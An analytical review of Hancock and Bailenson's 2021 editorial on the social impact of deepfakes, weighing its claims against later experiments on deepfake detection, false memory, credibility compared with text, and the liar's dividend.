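# Hancock and Bailenson's 2021 editorial on the social impact of deepfakes

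## What the editorial says

A deepfake is video, audio or an image that machine learning has made or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. In March 2021 Jeff Hancock and Jeremy Bailenson, communication researchers at Stanford University, published *The Social Impact of Deepfakes*, a four-page essay on how deepfakes might affect people's beliefs, memories and trust. Its two main claims are that fake video can mislead people more than false words can, and that fake video makes people doubt real video. Hardly anyone had tested either claim at the time, so Hancock and Bailenson argued mostly from older research on lying, vision and virtual reality. Their essay has since been cited in research papers and in a federal lawsuit over Minnesota's election deepfake law.

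Hancock studies deception and technology. His earlier articles in the same journal, *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, include one from 2012 on how LinkedIn affects lying on résumés. Bailenson studies virtual reality. The editorial uses earlier virtual reality studies that he co-wrote to predict the effects of deepfakes, and bases one of its claims about lie detection on a study that Hancock co-wrote.

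The essay is a guest editorial, which outside editors write to introduce a journal issue of articles they have gathered on one theme. Hancock and Bailenson had begun gathering articles by September 2019, when the International Society for Presence Research circulated their call for papers with a deadline of March 1, 2020. The editorial reports no experiment, and the strength of its claims depends on the 26 works it cites.

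### The Obama video and the arms race

The idea for the issue came from a 2018 visit to the University of Washington, where the computer scientist Steven Seitz presented a video in which Barack Obama appears to speak words that come from separate audio recordings. Hancock and Bailenson call the video "likely the most canonical, if not the original" deepfake. They were struck by how many social and psychological questions the presentation raised that almost no one had studied, and by Seitz's doubt that software for detecting fakes could keep up with software for making them.

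They explain this second point by way of the generative adversarial network, a method that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. It pairs two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into, for example, an image of a face. The discriminator takes in both real and generated images and outputs the probability that each one is real. Training alternates between them, adjusting the discriminator to separate the two kinds of image and the generator to make the discriminator err. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

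$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where the two terms are the probabilities of image *x* among real and generated images. If the generator ever matches the real images perfectly, the value is one half everywhere and the discriminator can only guess. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), which the editorial cites, compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. Hancock and Bailenson conclude that a successful model has, by definition, already beaten a detection method. Seitz, they report, spoke of an arms race in which the deceiving algorithms have the early advantage.

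The Obama system contained no adversarial network. The editorial's sentence could be about deepfakes in general, but it directly follows the description of the Obama video, and most readers will take it to cover that video. In *Synthesizing Obama* (2017), Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence moment by moment and carries a memory forward, to convert the sound of Obama's voice into the positions of 18 points around the lips. Their software then used image processing to produce the video. For each mouth shape, it picked the frames of an existing Obama video with the most similar mouths, took a weighted median of the pixels, sharpened the teeth using a reference frame and blended the result into the video. It also retimed the footage so that the head kept still when the voice paused. Training minimized the squared error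 in the predicted mouth shapes and used no discriminator. A later lip-sync system, *ObamaNet* (2018), used a neural network where *Synthesizing Obama* had used traditional computer vision, and its developers listed that as a main difference between the two.

The editorial also gets two smaller details wrong. It says "a few hours of simple audio clips" drove the video, but Suwajanakorn and colleagues used 17 hours of Obama's weekly addresses and found that the lip sync was still improving between 7 and 14 hours of training data. It also says the synthetic Obama mouthed a recording of his younger self "perfectly". The researchers judged the lip sync on a 1990 recording reasonable, and added that quality declined as a voice became less like the training audio.

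The reasoning also has a gap even where adversarial networks are used. A generator that fools its discriminator has beaten only the detector that guided its training, and another detector may still catch its fakes. Wang, Zhang and Owens (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a standard image classifier on pictures from a single generator, ProGAN. The classifier then recognized pictures from many generators it hadn't been trained on, including the newly released StyleGAN2, so detection still worked in 2019, at least for still images.

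Later evidence supports Seitz's pessimism better than it supports Seitz's argument for it. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine published detectors on short clips of people speaking in public, 271 of them real and 2,420 made by seven recent video generators. On a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation of real from fake, the detectors scored between 44.0 and 69.7, compared with 75.6 to 94.3 on a 2025 collection of face swaps and talking faces. All nine had been trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, and the main test allowed no retraining. The detectors failed to keep up with new generators, as one would expect in an arms race, but the test doesn't show whether a detector with the right training data could catch these clips.

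### Detecting a lie and detecting a fake

Hancock and Bailenson then turn from machines to people, who they say judge whether a message is true or deceptive only slightly better than chance. This finding comes from Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), which pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They classified 61% of truths correctly but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Hancock and Bailenson attribute the low accuracy to the lack of a reliable signal that a person is lying ("there is no Pinocchio's nose") and to people's tendency to trust each other.

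Hancock and Bailenson add that the medium makes no difference to how well people detect lies, which is nearly right. Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy between written transcripts, audio, and video with sound, but judges who saw silent video were right only 50.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for those who also had sound. Bond and DePaulo suspect that silent video makes people rely on the stereotype that liars look tormented.

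On this basis Hancock and Bailenson write that detection rates for deepfakes "are likely similar to other media". This is a guess based on a loose analogy. Judges in lie detection experiments watch a real person and decide whether the words are sincere, while viewers of a possible deepfake have to decide whether the filmed event happened. These are separate questions, since genuine footage can contain a lie and a deepfake can show someone saying something true. The clues also differ. The Obama system occasionally gave its subject a double chin, which could help a viewer spot the fake but not judge whether the speaker was honest. Hancock and Bailenson partly concede the difference when they note that most research on deception in video has dealt with the verbal content of speech.

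How good was the guess? A meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants carries its answer in its title, *As good as chance*. Two recent studies report accuracy on real and fake videos separately, *Is this real?* and the human test that Shykula and colleagues ran on their silent five-second clips. Set beside the older figures for lies, their results look like this:

| Study | Genuine items judged correctly | False items judged correctly | Average |
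|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and DePaulo, truths and lies | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| *Is this real?*, videos | 75% | 50% | 63% |
| Shykula and colleagues, videos | 76.0% | 52.6% | 64.3% |

People lean toward belief in all three rows, and more strongly for video. Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as near chance, but their participants called only 24% of the real clips fake, so they could tell the two kinds apart to some degree, and rather better than people tell lies from truths. The bigger difference is that lie detection rates are more stable, varying little from one study to the next. In the deepfake study, participants caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other recent collections, and the rate fell to 52.6% only on the new, wholly generated scenes. Any single figure for deepfake detection therefore goes out of date, whereas the 54% for lies has not.

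### Why the impact could be greater

Hancock and Bailenson call detection rates "likely similar", but add in the same sentence that the impact of a deepfake "has the potential to be greater than that of verbal deception". Whether people notice a fake doesn't settle how it affects them. Someone may believe a fake clip and not be affected by it, or know that a clip is fake and still think worse of the person in it. Hancock and Bailenson raise a similar case when they ask whether a film that digitally portrays a dead actress could weaken viewers' memory of her death, even though viewers know the film is fiction. Even if people are equally bad at spotting false text and false video, video might do far more damage, or the same amount.

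Hancock and Bailenson begin their case for greater impact with vision. When sight and hearing compete, people often rely on sight. The standard demonstration is the Colavita effect, named after the psychologist Frank Colavita. A participant has two response keys, one for sounds and one for lights, and must react as fast as possible. Typically, 40% of the trials present only a sound, 40% only a light, and 20% both at once, which requires pressing both keys. People respond to single signals without trouble, but on the combined trials they often press only the light key and miss the sound.

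According to the review chapter *The Colavita Visual Dominance Effect* (2012), the effect persists even when participants rate the sound as twice as intense as the light. It also persists when participants have a separate key for trials that combine light and sound, so the difficulty of pressing two keys at once cannot explain it. But it disappears when 90% of the trials combine the two, which, according to the chapter, suggests that how people prepare their responses matters a good deal. This is a problem for an argument about video, where picture and sound nearly always arrive together. A bigger problem is that participants in these experiments miss a tone under time pressure but don't come to believe anything false. The effect shows that sight can crowd out hearing, but linking it to persuasion requires further evidence.

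Hancock and Bailenson cite research on television news and political knowledge, which found that people recall visual messages better than verbal ones. A falsehood that people remember can do harm for longer, though remembering a clip doesn't necessarily mean believing it. They also cite virtual reality experiments in which watching a digital double of themselves gave people false memories and changed their behavior.

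The editorial relies more on the realism heuristic, a mental shortcut from the communication scholar S. Shyam Sundar's 2008 model of how people judge credibility. People trust audiovisual content more than text because it looks and sounds more like the real world. Of the editorial's mechanisms, this one is the most directly about belief, since it predicts that a false claim will convince more people as a video than as a paragraph. Researchers can test that by showing different groups the same falsehood in different forms. Hancock and Bailenson cite no such experiment with deepfakes at this point, so "potential" is the right word for what they had. They then connect the same trust in video to the philosopher Don Fallis's worry that video will stop being good evidence once people know how easily it can be faked.

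### Spam, advertising and suspicion

After several discouraging paragraphs, Hancock and Bailenson object that their own account assumes a rather passive viewer, when people have been adapting to new kinds of deception for millennia. They draw on the communication researcher Timothy Levine, who holds that people believe others until they have reason to be suspicious. Levine calls this the truth default, though Hancock and Bailenson write "trust default". People leave this state when they encounter inconsistent information, when a third party warns them or when someone teaches them about a new trick.

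Their first example is email spam, which works much less well than it once did, "in part because people are aware of it". The qualification is needed because automatic filters also keep most spam out of sight, and the editorial offers no data to separate the two causes. The second example is advertising. Beer advertisements suggest that drinkers will have beautiful friends, but over time consumers build up expectations about advertising that keep them on guard. The 2017 article they cite here, by Kim and Hancock, is however about how advertorials, advertisements laid out like news articles, stop consumers from applying those expectations. A deepfake in a news feed is more like an advertorial than a beer commercial, since nothing marks it as something to be wary of. So the parallel supports their optimism mainly where viewers see a label or warning before the deepfake.

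Attempts to teach people to spot fakes have had modest success so far. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on faces reached 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve it. They called this considerably higher than usual but urged caution about its practical value. The systematic review *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* covered 40 studies and found mixed results for such interventions. These findings don't refute the editorial's point, which is more about wariness than skill, because a person can learn to distrust an unsourced clip without getting better at spotting its flaws.

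### The people in the videos

After discussing how deepfakes affect viewers' beliefs and trust, the editorial devotes one paragraph to the person whose face appears. Hancock and Bailenson note that one of the most common early uses of deepfakes was pornography, typically with someone's face placed on another person's body without consent. They write that the effect on a victim's life could be "devastating", and they foresee extortion, humiliation and harassment. The paragraph cites no studies. They acknowledge that research was limited, and they reason from the power of images to alter beliefs and from what such a video could do to the victim's own sense of identity. It is odd that the editorial gives this harm, which was already common, far less room than the threat to public trust, which was still largely a forecast.

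The law has since begun to target the tools themselves. On May 7, 2026, Minnesota enacted a ban on AI "nudification", the generation of fake nude images of real people, and it took effect on August 1. On September 4, a federal court refused to suspend the law while xAI, the company behind the image generator Grok Imagine, challenges it (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026).

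### The articles in the issue

The rest of the editorial introduces the issue's articles, which Hancock and Bailenson place in "the very first wave of empirical work" on the social effects of deepfakes. Several examine how people were using and discussing the technology. Lee and colleagues analyzed viewers' comments on the ten most popular deepfakes on YouTube, Brooks studied Reddit discussions from 2018 for attitudes toward deepfakes and possible remedies, and Cochran and Napshin asked students how worried they were and how much responsibility platforms should bear.

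Hancock and Bailenson describe two experiments on how people respond to seeing themselves in a deepfake. Wu and colleagues had young women rate their own appearance before and after seeing an image that blended their face with a celebrity's. The effects were positive, and Hancock and Bailenson suggest that the study opens the way to research on beneficial uses of deepfakes. Weisman and Peña found that seeing a computer-generated talking head with their own face lowered participants' emotional trust in AI. The software left strange artifacts around the eyes, and the eeriness of the faces accounted for part of the drop, so better software might well produce a different result.

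On countermeasures, Hwang and colleagues tested a media literacy program in Korea, and Iacobucci and colleagues examined whether priming people helps them recognize deepfakes. Iacobucci's team also found that deepfakes were more likely to deceive people who are prone to believing false information. The final article reviews Canadian policy on deepfake pornography, and so gives the victims more attention than the introduction does.

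## Whether deepfake video misleads people more than text or photographs

Many deepfake studies cannot show whether video misleads people more than text, because they have no group that reads the same falsehood as text. Several of the studies that do have a text group measure false memory, which is a memory of an event that never happened or happened differently.

### Watching a double of yourself

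Hancock and Bailenson call virtual reality the best starting point for understanding deepfakes, because its researchers can build a doppelganger, a three-dimensional model of a particular person. Software works out the person's shape from ordinary photographs, and a stock animation then makes the model move. In a headset or on flat video, the person watches their double do something they have never done.

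The editorial's claim about memory comes from Segovia and Bailenson's *Virtually True* (2009), an experiment with 55 preschool and elementary school children. The researchers randomly assigned the children to four groups. One group imagined an event that had never happened to them, such as swimming with whales. A second watched a virtual version of themselves doing it, a third watched a virtual version of another child doing it, and an idle group got no prompt. Interviewers questioned every child before the prompt, right after it and about five days later.

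Preschoolers were equally likely to form false memories in all four conditions. Elementary school children who saw their own double formed significantly more false memories than the idle group, as did those who only imagined the event. With a correction for unequal variances, the difference between the double and idle groups was significant right after the prompt (p = .03) but only marginal five days later (p = .06). These findings are not very secure, because an even split would put only about seven children of each age group in each condition.

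Hancock and Bailenson write that watching your own doppelganger causes false memories "compared with watching scenes of another person", but the significant differences in the original paper's abstract are with the idle group, not with the children who watched someone else. Imagining the event also produced false memories, which complicates an argument about the power of realistic images. And most political deepfakes don't show the viewer, so even a solid result about doppelgangers would be of little help in judging their effects.

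### A fake joke and a stranger called Chris

The editorial's other main evidence is closer to the deepfakes people worry about. Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020), in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, made a five-second clip in which a leading Dutch Christian Democrat appears to joke, "But, as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it." They generated the voice with a model trained on about 12 hours of the politician's speech, and matched the lips to it with the kind of lip-sync technique used for the Obama video. The researchers admit the mouth sometimes looked like a ventriloquist's dummy's, but only 12 participants said the clip seemed manipulated.

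About half of the 278 participants saw the deepfake, and the rest saw the genuine interview clip. Attitudes toward the politician averaged 4.31 on a seven-point scale after the deepfake and 4.62 after the genuine clip, a significant difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Attitudes toward the party did not differ significantly.

The experiment also simulated microtargeting, which means using personal data to send a political message to the people it is likely to affect most. The editorial reports that aiming the deepfake at groups likely to take offense, "e.g., Christians", amplified its effect. This is wrong about Christians in general, whose attitudes did not shift significantly, while those of nonreligious participants did (4.15 against 4.62). Dobber and colleagues found a larger effect only among very religious Christians who had voted for the party before, a group of 24 people,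 of whom 14 saw the deepfake and 10 saw the genuine clip. The reported p-value of .04 for this group's attitudes toward the politician fits a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about .08.

The experiment shows that a fake joke can hurt a politician. It can't show whether the video did more harm than a written report of the same joke would have, because no participants read such a report.

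A much larger project has the same gap. Hughes, Fried and colleagues report seven studies with 2,558 participants in *Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people's attitudes and intentions*. Participants learned about a stranger called Chris from genuine or deepfaked recordings in which he said either very flattering or very damning things about himself. Deepfakes were 91% as effective as genuine recordings at shifting stated attitudes, and they also worked on participants who had correctly spotted the fake. The shifts were far larger than in the Dutch experiment, which is unsurprising because participants knew nothing else about Chris and the comparison was between praise and condemnation. If anything, the shifts were larger with a faked voice alone than with faked video. This doesn't fit well with an argument based on the dominance of vision, though the audio and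 video versions came from separate experiments.

Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that deepfakes lowered support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake, and that fact-checks did not fully repair the harm. This again leaves open whether the harm from a written smear would fade any faster.

Some older experiments with conventionally doctored video compare seeing a video with being told about it. In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) describe a 2010 experiment in which Wade and colleagues showed some participants a doctored video of a fellow participant cheating at a gambling task, and merely told others that such a video existed. Those who saw the video were three times as likely to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating. This is good evidence for the editorial's view,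 though some may have signed because the video looked like proof rather than because they remembered anything.

### A picture and 45 words

Hancock and Bailenson mention "dozens of studies" of false memories and social influence from altered still images, but the one they cite as an example counts against their argument. In *Actually, a picture is worth less than 45 words* (2005), Garry and Wade gave people either a doctored photograph or a short written account of a childhood hot air balloon ride that never happened. Participants then spent a week trying to remember the ride along with three real events. Murphy and colleagues report that 80% of those who read the account formed a false memory, compared with 50% of those who saw the photograph.

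Garry and Wade suggest that a narrative makes the event feel more familiar than a photograph does. According to Murphy and colleagues, this may be because a person who reads about the ride has to imagine the basket and the view, and may later mistake what they imagined for a memory. A photograph supplies those details, so the viewer imagines less. This could also explain why imagination alone produced false memories in Segovia and Bailenson's older children.

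This account belongs to a broader theory called source monitoring, which holds that people infer where a mental image came from by checking qualities such as how vivid and plausible it is. But the theory can also support the opposite prediction, because a realistic video makes an event easy to picture, and something that comes to mind easily can feel like a memory. Only direct comparisons can show whether text or video misleads people more.

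The first large comparison of deepfakes with other formats appeared the month after the editorial. In *Deepfake false memories*, Murphy and Flynn (2021) reported two experiments in which 682 participants saw fake news stories as text, text with a photograph, or text with a deepfake. Participants rated the deepfakes as convincing, and some came to remember the invented events. But the deepfakes did not consistently produce more false memories than the other two formats.

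The word "consistently" reflects a mixed result. According to 1cademy's *Experiment 1 in "Deepfake False Memories" Results* (2021), a page of study notes on the paper, a story about *The Shining* produced more false memories with a photograph or a deepfake than as text alone, but a story about Barack Obama did not. Because the photograph also had this effect, the increase may have had little to do with moving images.

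In the 2023 film study, Murphy and colleagues presented 436 participants with six film remakes each, four real and two invented, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. Every film came with a short description, and half also came with a clip, which for the invented films was a deepfake. On average, 49% of participants "remembered" an invented film, and the deepfake made no significant difference for any of the invented films. The 49% is less surprising than it sounds because it includes people who said they had only heard of the remake. This loose definition applied with or without a clip, so it doesn't bias the comparison, though it could hide a difference in more detailed memories.

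The same study has another result relevant to the realism heuristic, the tendency to trust video because it resembles the world. After telling participants that some of the films might be invented, the researchers asked them to rate how likely each one was to be real, from 0 to 100. Real films scored 70.8 with a clip and 61.7 without, while invented films scored 29.0 with a clip and 30.1 without. At least among people who had just been warned, video made the real films more believable but not the invented ones.

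In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with industry partners and a professional actor to make new political deepfakes. They found that the videos were about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio.

In the newest political experiment, *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) had a first-year undergraduate make deepfakes of Irish politicians with easily available online tools, then tested them on 443 people. They conclude that the fakes were not consistently more effective than simple text. But Hedrih (2025), describing the same experiment in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that false memories were more common with deepfakes, at 6% for text, 14% for audio or video deepfakes, and 25% for a better deepfake made with a paid service. The fakes reduced willingness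 to vote for Simon Harris but not for Mary Lou McDonald, and for Harris the audio-only version reduced it more than the paid-service video.

### Edited photographs set in motion

In *Synthetic Human Memories*, a team led by the MIT Media Lab (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) gave 200 people two minutes to look through 24 photographs, then had them play Pac-Man for two minutes. Four groups of about 50 people then each saw a different second set of images. The control group saw the original photographs again. Another group saw the set with 12 of the 24 photographs edited by AI, for instance to change a bride's expression or add a military vehicle. The other two groups saw five-second AI-generated videos, one group's made from the originals and the other's from the edited set. Finally, everyone answered questions about the original photographs, and the researchers counted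 each wrong answer about the 12 photographs chosen for editing as a false memory.

The control group gave false answers 18.9% of the time. The rate was 23.7% for videos of the original photographs, 31.4% for edited stills and 38.7% for videos of edited photographs, which is 2.05 times the control rate. All groups saw a label saying the images were AI-enhanced, but it evidently didn't prevent the errors.

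Most of the increase came from the editing, which raised the rate by 12.5 percentage points. Video added another 7.3 points, but Pataranutaporn and colleagues do not report that difference as significant. However, people who saw videos of the edited photographs gave significantly fewer correct answers than people who saw edited stills, and were significantly more confident in their false ones. The experiment therefore gives modest support to the idea that video distorts memory more than a still image does. It had no text condition, so it did not test whether video distorts memory more than words do.

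### Why the results differ

The table lists the false-memory rates, but they can't be compared across rows because each team defined and measured false memory differently.

| Experiment | What people falsely remembered | Fake picture or video | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garry and Wade | A childhood balloon ride | 50% (photograph) | 80% (text) |
| Murphy and colleagues, films | *The Shining* remake | 40% | 39% (text) |
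| | *Captain Marvel* remake | 75% | 70% (text) |
| | *The Matrix* remake | 39% | 45% (text) |
| | *Indiana Jones* remake | 42% | 44% (text) |
| Murphy and colleagues, politicians | A political scandal, student's deepfake | 14% (audio or video) | 6% (text) |
| | A political scandal, paid-service deepfake | 25% | 6% (text) |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Details of a photograph | 38.7% | 18.9% (original photograph) |

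Much of the apparent conflict comes from the different comparison groups, shown in the last column. The MIT control group saw the correct photographs a second time, which could only help their accuracy, so almost any misleading material would have seemed powerful by comparison. In the film study, everyone read the false claim, and the experiment measured only what a clip added to it. A deepfake can therefore produce twice as many errors as a second look at the correct photographs, yet add nothing to the effect of a false claim people have already read.

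The kind of memory probably matters too. An edited picture can directly replace a visual detail, such as whether a bride was smiling. One sentence can fully convey the claim that Will Smith starred in a remake of *The Matrix*, so a clip adds little. To falsely remember a childhood balloon ride, a person has to construct an experience of their own, and a story may prompt more of that than a photograph does. None of these experiments varied only the kind of event, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

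The evidence is mixed on whether better deepfakes mislead people more. Among the deepfakes of Irish politicians, those made by a paid service produced more false memories than those a student made with free tools. In the film study, participants rated the *Indiana Jones* clip the most convincing of the four, at 72 out of 100, but it produced no more false memories than text did.

### The evidence as a whole

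Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, found 22 peer-reviewed experiments and surveys, published up to April 2024, on how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behavior. Only six compared deepfakes with other formats such as text. The two that measured memory found no greater effect from deepfakes than from the other formats. Of the four that measured credibility, two found deepfakes no more credible than text, and two found them more credible and more vivid.

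One of the two favorable studies, by Hwang and colleagues, appeared in the editorial's own special issue. It compared a text-only message with text plus a deepfake, and participants found the deepfake version more credible. Hancock and Bailenson praise the study's Korean media literacy program but don't mention this result, which they could have cited as direct support for their claim.

Ching and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't show deepfakes to be uniquely persuasive, and that speculation has far outpaced research. That seems a fair judgment of the claims people were making, but it isn't evidence that video and text are equally persuasive. Six is a small number of studies, and the two on memory aren't independent, since Murphy co-wrote both of them and the review. Only four of the 20 experiments reported testing the quality of their deepfakes by checking how credible they were,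 so a null result could mean that video is no more persuasive than other media or just that the fake was poor.

None of the 22 studies followed people over time. Ching and colleagues raise the possibility of a sleeper effect, in which a person remembers a message but forgets the reason for doubting it. If people remember images better than words, as the editorial argues, a deepfake might become more misleading than text over several weeks even if the two are equally misleading at first. The Irish team did contact people again, but only after telling them which stories were false, so their follow-up tested the correction rather than how long the fake's influence lasts.

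Experiments with newer generators suggest that poor quality is becoming less of an explanation. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged clips from systems including Google's Veo 3. They called 57% of the clips generated from a text prompt real, not far below the 64% for genuine footage. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), however, viewers gave a message an average credibility of 5.64 when both the video and the narration were synthetic, against 6.18 for the original.

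*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) also used current tools, including OpenAI's Sora 2, but studied whether people could identify the videos and would share them. Neither that experiment nor *Synthetic Realities* showed people the same falsehood as text. The text comparisons above mostly used face swaps and lip-synced clips made with earlier tools, so their null results may not apply to fully generated scenes that viewers accept as real almost as often as real footage.

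## Whether deepfakes make people distrust genuine video

The editorial's second main claim is that people have more reason to doubt genuine video as convincing fakes become common. Hancock and Bailenson take this argument from the philosopher Don Fallis's *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), where "epistemic threat" means a threat to knowledge. Deepfakes can threaten knowledge without making anyone believe something false, because people also lose knowledge when they refuse to believe something true.

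### How fakes reduce the value of genuine video

People trust video partly because faking it used to be slow and expensive, according to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019). Once fakes are cheap, someone watching a genuine clip has to consider that it may be fake. Hancock and Bailenson fear that this doubt could seriously undermine journalism and people's shared understanding of the world.

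Fallis makes the idea precise with a definition from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. As Cavedon-Taylor, in *Deepfakes*, explains, a signal *R* carries the information that *S* is true if the signal is more likely when *S* is true than when it is false:

$$P(R \mid S) > P(R \mid \text{not } S)$$

The bigger the difference, the more information the signal carries. Fallis's example is the coral snake, whose red, yellow and black stripes indicate venom. Harmless king snakes have similar stripes, and the more of them there are, the less an animal can learn from seeing stripes, even though coral snakes are still just as venomous.

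Suppose, for example, that 100 out of 1,000 politicians have taken a bribe, and that hidden cameras filmed 20 of them doing it. Forgers then make fake clips of some of the 900 honest politicians taking bribes, at most one per politician. A viewer sees one of the clips, genuine or fake, and cannot tell which kind it is.

| Genuine clips | Fake clips | Share of clips that are fake | How many times likelier a clip is for a guilty politician than an honest one | Chance that the politician in the clip is guilty |
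|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 180 | 95% |
| 20 | 20 | 50% | 9 | 50% |
| 20 | 60 | 75% | 3 | 25% |
| 20 | 180 | 90% | 1 | 10% |

In the last row, 20% of guilty politicians and 20% of honest ones appear in a clip, so after seeing a clip, the chance that the politician is guilty is still 10%, the same as for a politician picked at random. The 20 genuine clips are the same in every row, but a sensible viewer would believe them only in the first.

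The size of the loss depends on how many convincing fakes there are. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, reply to Fallis that deepfakes may well produce more false positives and still pose a negligible threat. In one example, going from one fake to two lowers the chance of guilt only from 95% to 91%.

The table also assumes that viewers know how common fakes are. Viewers who underestimate this will believe too many fakes, and those who overestimate it will reject good evidence. Hancock and Bailenson write as if deepfakes and awareness of them spread together, but news coverage could make people suspicious long before they encounter many deepfakes. Experiments are needed to find out whether people have become more suspicious of genuine video.

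### What the Obama experiment measured

The editorial's evidence is one experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick of Loughborough University, which Hancock and Bailenson say "worryingly bears this philosophical account out". Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain one of three versions of a 2018 BuzzFeed video in which a fake Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. The full version reveals that the actor Jordan Peele is providing the voice. The other two, lasting 4 and 26 seconds, end before the reveal.

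Afterwards, the researchers asked viewers whether Obama had ever called Trump the insulting name used in the video. They counted "yes" as a sign that the viewer had been deceived and "I don't know" as a sign of uncertainty.

| Version | "Yes" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, no reveal | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26 seconds, no reveal | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

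The shortened versions deceived no more people than the full one, but left significantly more people uncertain. In a summary published by Good Authority, a political science site, the researchers conclude that the biggest danger to democracy may come from distrust rather than deception.

Hancock and Bailenson report that the deepfake increased people's uncertainty "about media in general". This is wrong, because the question was about one alleged remark by Obama, and someone who trusted the BBC completely could still answer "I don't know". The word "ever" also gave people a reason to answer this way, since nobody can know everything Obama has said in private. The wording would have affected all three groups equally, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it makes the answer a poor measure of a general loss of confidence.

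The experiment also asked more broadly how much people trusted political news on social media. Watching a shortened version had no significant direct effect on the answers, but Vaccari and Chadwick found an indirect effect through uncertainty. People who saw a shortened version were 8.5 percentage points more likely to be uncertain, and uncertain people scored 0.175 lower on trust, after adjusting for how much trust they had reported before the video. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of −0.015, which is very small if the four possible answers, from "not at all" to "a great deal", are one point apart. Adding the direct effect of +0.005 brings the total to about −0.01, too small to distinguish from zero.

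The second step is also a correlation. Vaccari and Chadwick randomly assigned people to videos, but they didn't randomly assign who became uncertain, so something else about the uncertain people might explain their lower trust. The study also had no group that saw no deepfake, so the shortened versions may not have lowered anyone's trust. The reveal in the educational version may instead have raised trust by reassuring people, and Vaccari and Chadwick acknowledge that their result can also mean that this version raised trust.

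The experiment's most serious limitation as evidence for Fallis's argument is that no participant judged a genuine video. The results are compatible with a loss of trust in real footage, but they support the argument much less strongly than Hancock and Bailenson suggest.

### The liar's dividend

Later writers often discuss Fallis's worry together with the "liar's dividend", a term from the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. They point out that a person caught on genuine video can call it a deepfake, and that this excuse becomes more believable as the public learns how good fakes can be. The editorial doesn't use the term or cite their article, *Deep Fakes* (2019).

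Fallis describes how viewers lose out by learning less from video, while the liar's dividend is what someone gains by exploiting that loss. Viewers can lose out even when nobody is lying, for instance if they ignore a genuine video of a flood. A liar needs only enough doubt to keep their supporters. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023) also treats the two separately, and notes that the uncertainty from either can make it easier for people to believe what suits them.

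According to Cavedon-Taylor, the philosopher Regina Rini argues that recordings expose false statements and also discourage people from making them, because anyone might be recording. If public figures can dismiss any recording as fake, they have less reason to tell the truth.

The tactic of dismissing genuine recordings as fake is older than deepfakes. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were genuine. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether such claims work. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022, using real scandals in which four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, some participants learned only of the scandal, while others also read a response the researchers had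 written for the politician. In one kind of response, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents.

Two of the experiments presented the scandal as either a video or its transcript. The responses were effective when the scandal was presented as text. Across four experiments, the response about uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and the one about opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%.

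The responses worked against video in only one of four tests. In November 2022, the response blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, though it had failed against video in February 2021. Schiff and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the change. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had dropped from 22% to 8%, which fits Chesney and Citron's prediction, but the later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections and recruited people from a different platform.

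The difference between text and video is good evidence that people still gave genuine video considerable weight in 2022, though part of the difference may come from how the denials were worded. The politicians in the video condition had to claim that someone had made a deepfake, while those in the text condition only had to say that the story was false, which is easier to believe.

Another result raises doubts about how much of the dividend comes from fears of fakery. In a text-only experiment, calling the story misinformation raised support by 0.06 standard deviations more than a plain denial did, which was not a statistically significant difference. Politicians who called a story misinformation may have gained support simply because they denied it. Plain denials may themselves work better than they used to because people now expect false stories, but the experiment couldn't test this.

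Schiff and colleagues had expected the false claims to lower trust in the media as well, but the claims made no significant difference compared with saying nothing. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the reporters were right. These results are for a single false claim, so they don't rule out a gradual effect from years of such claims.

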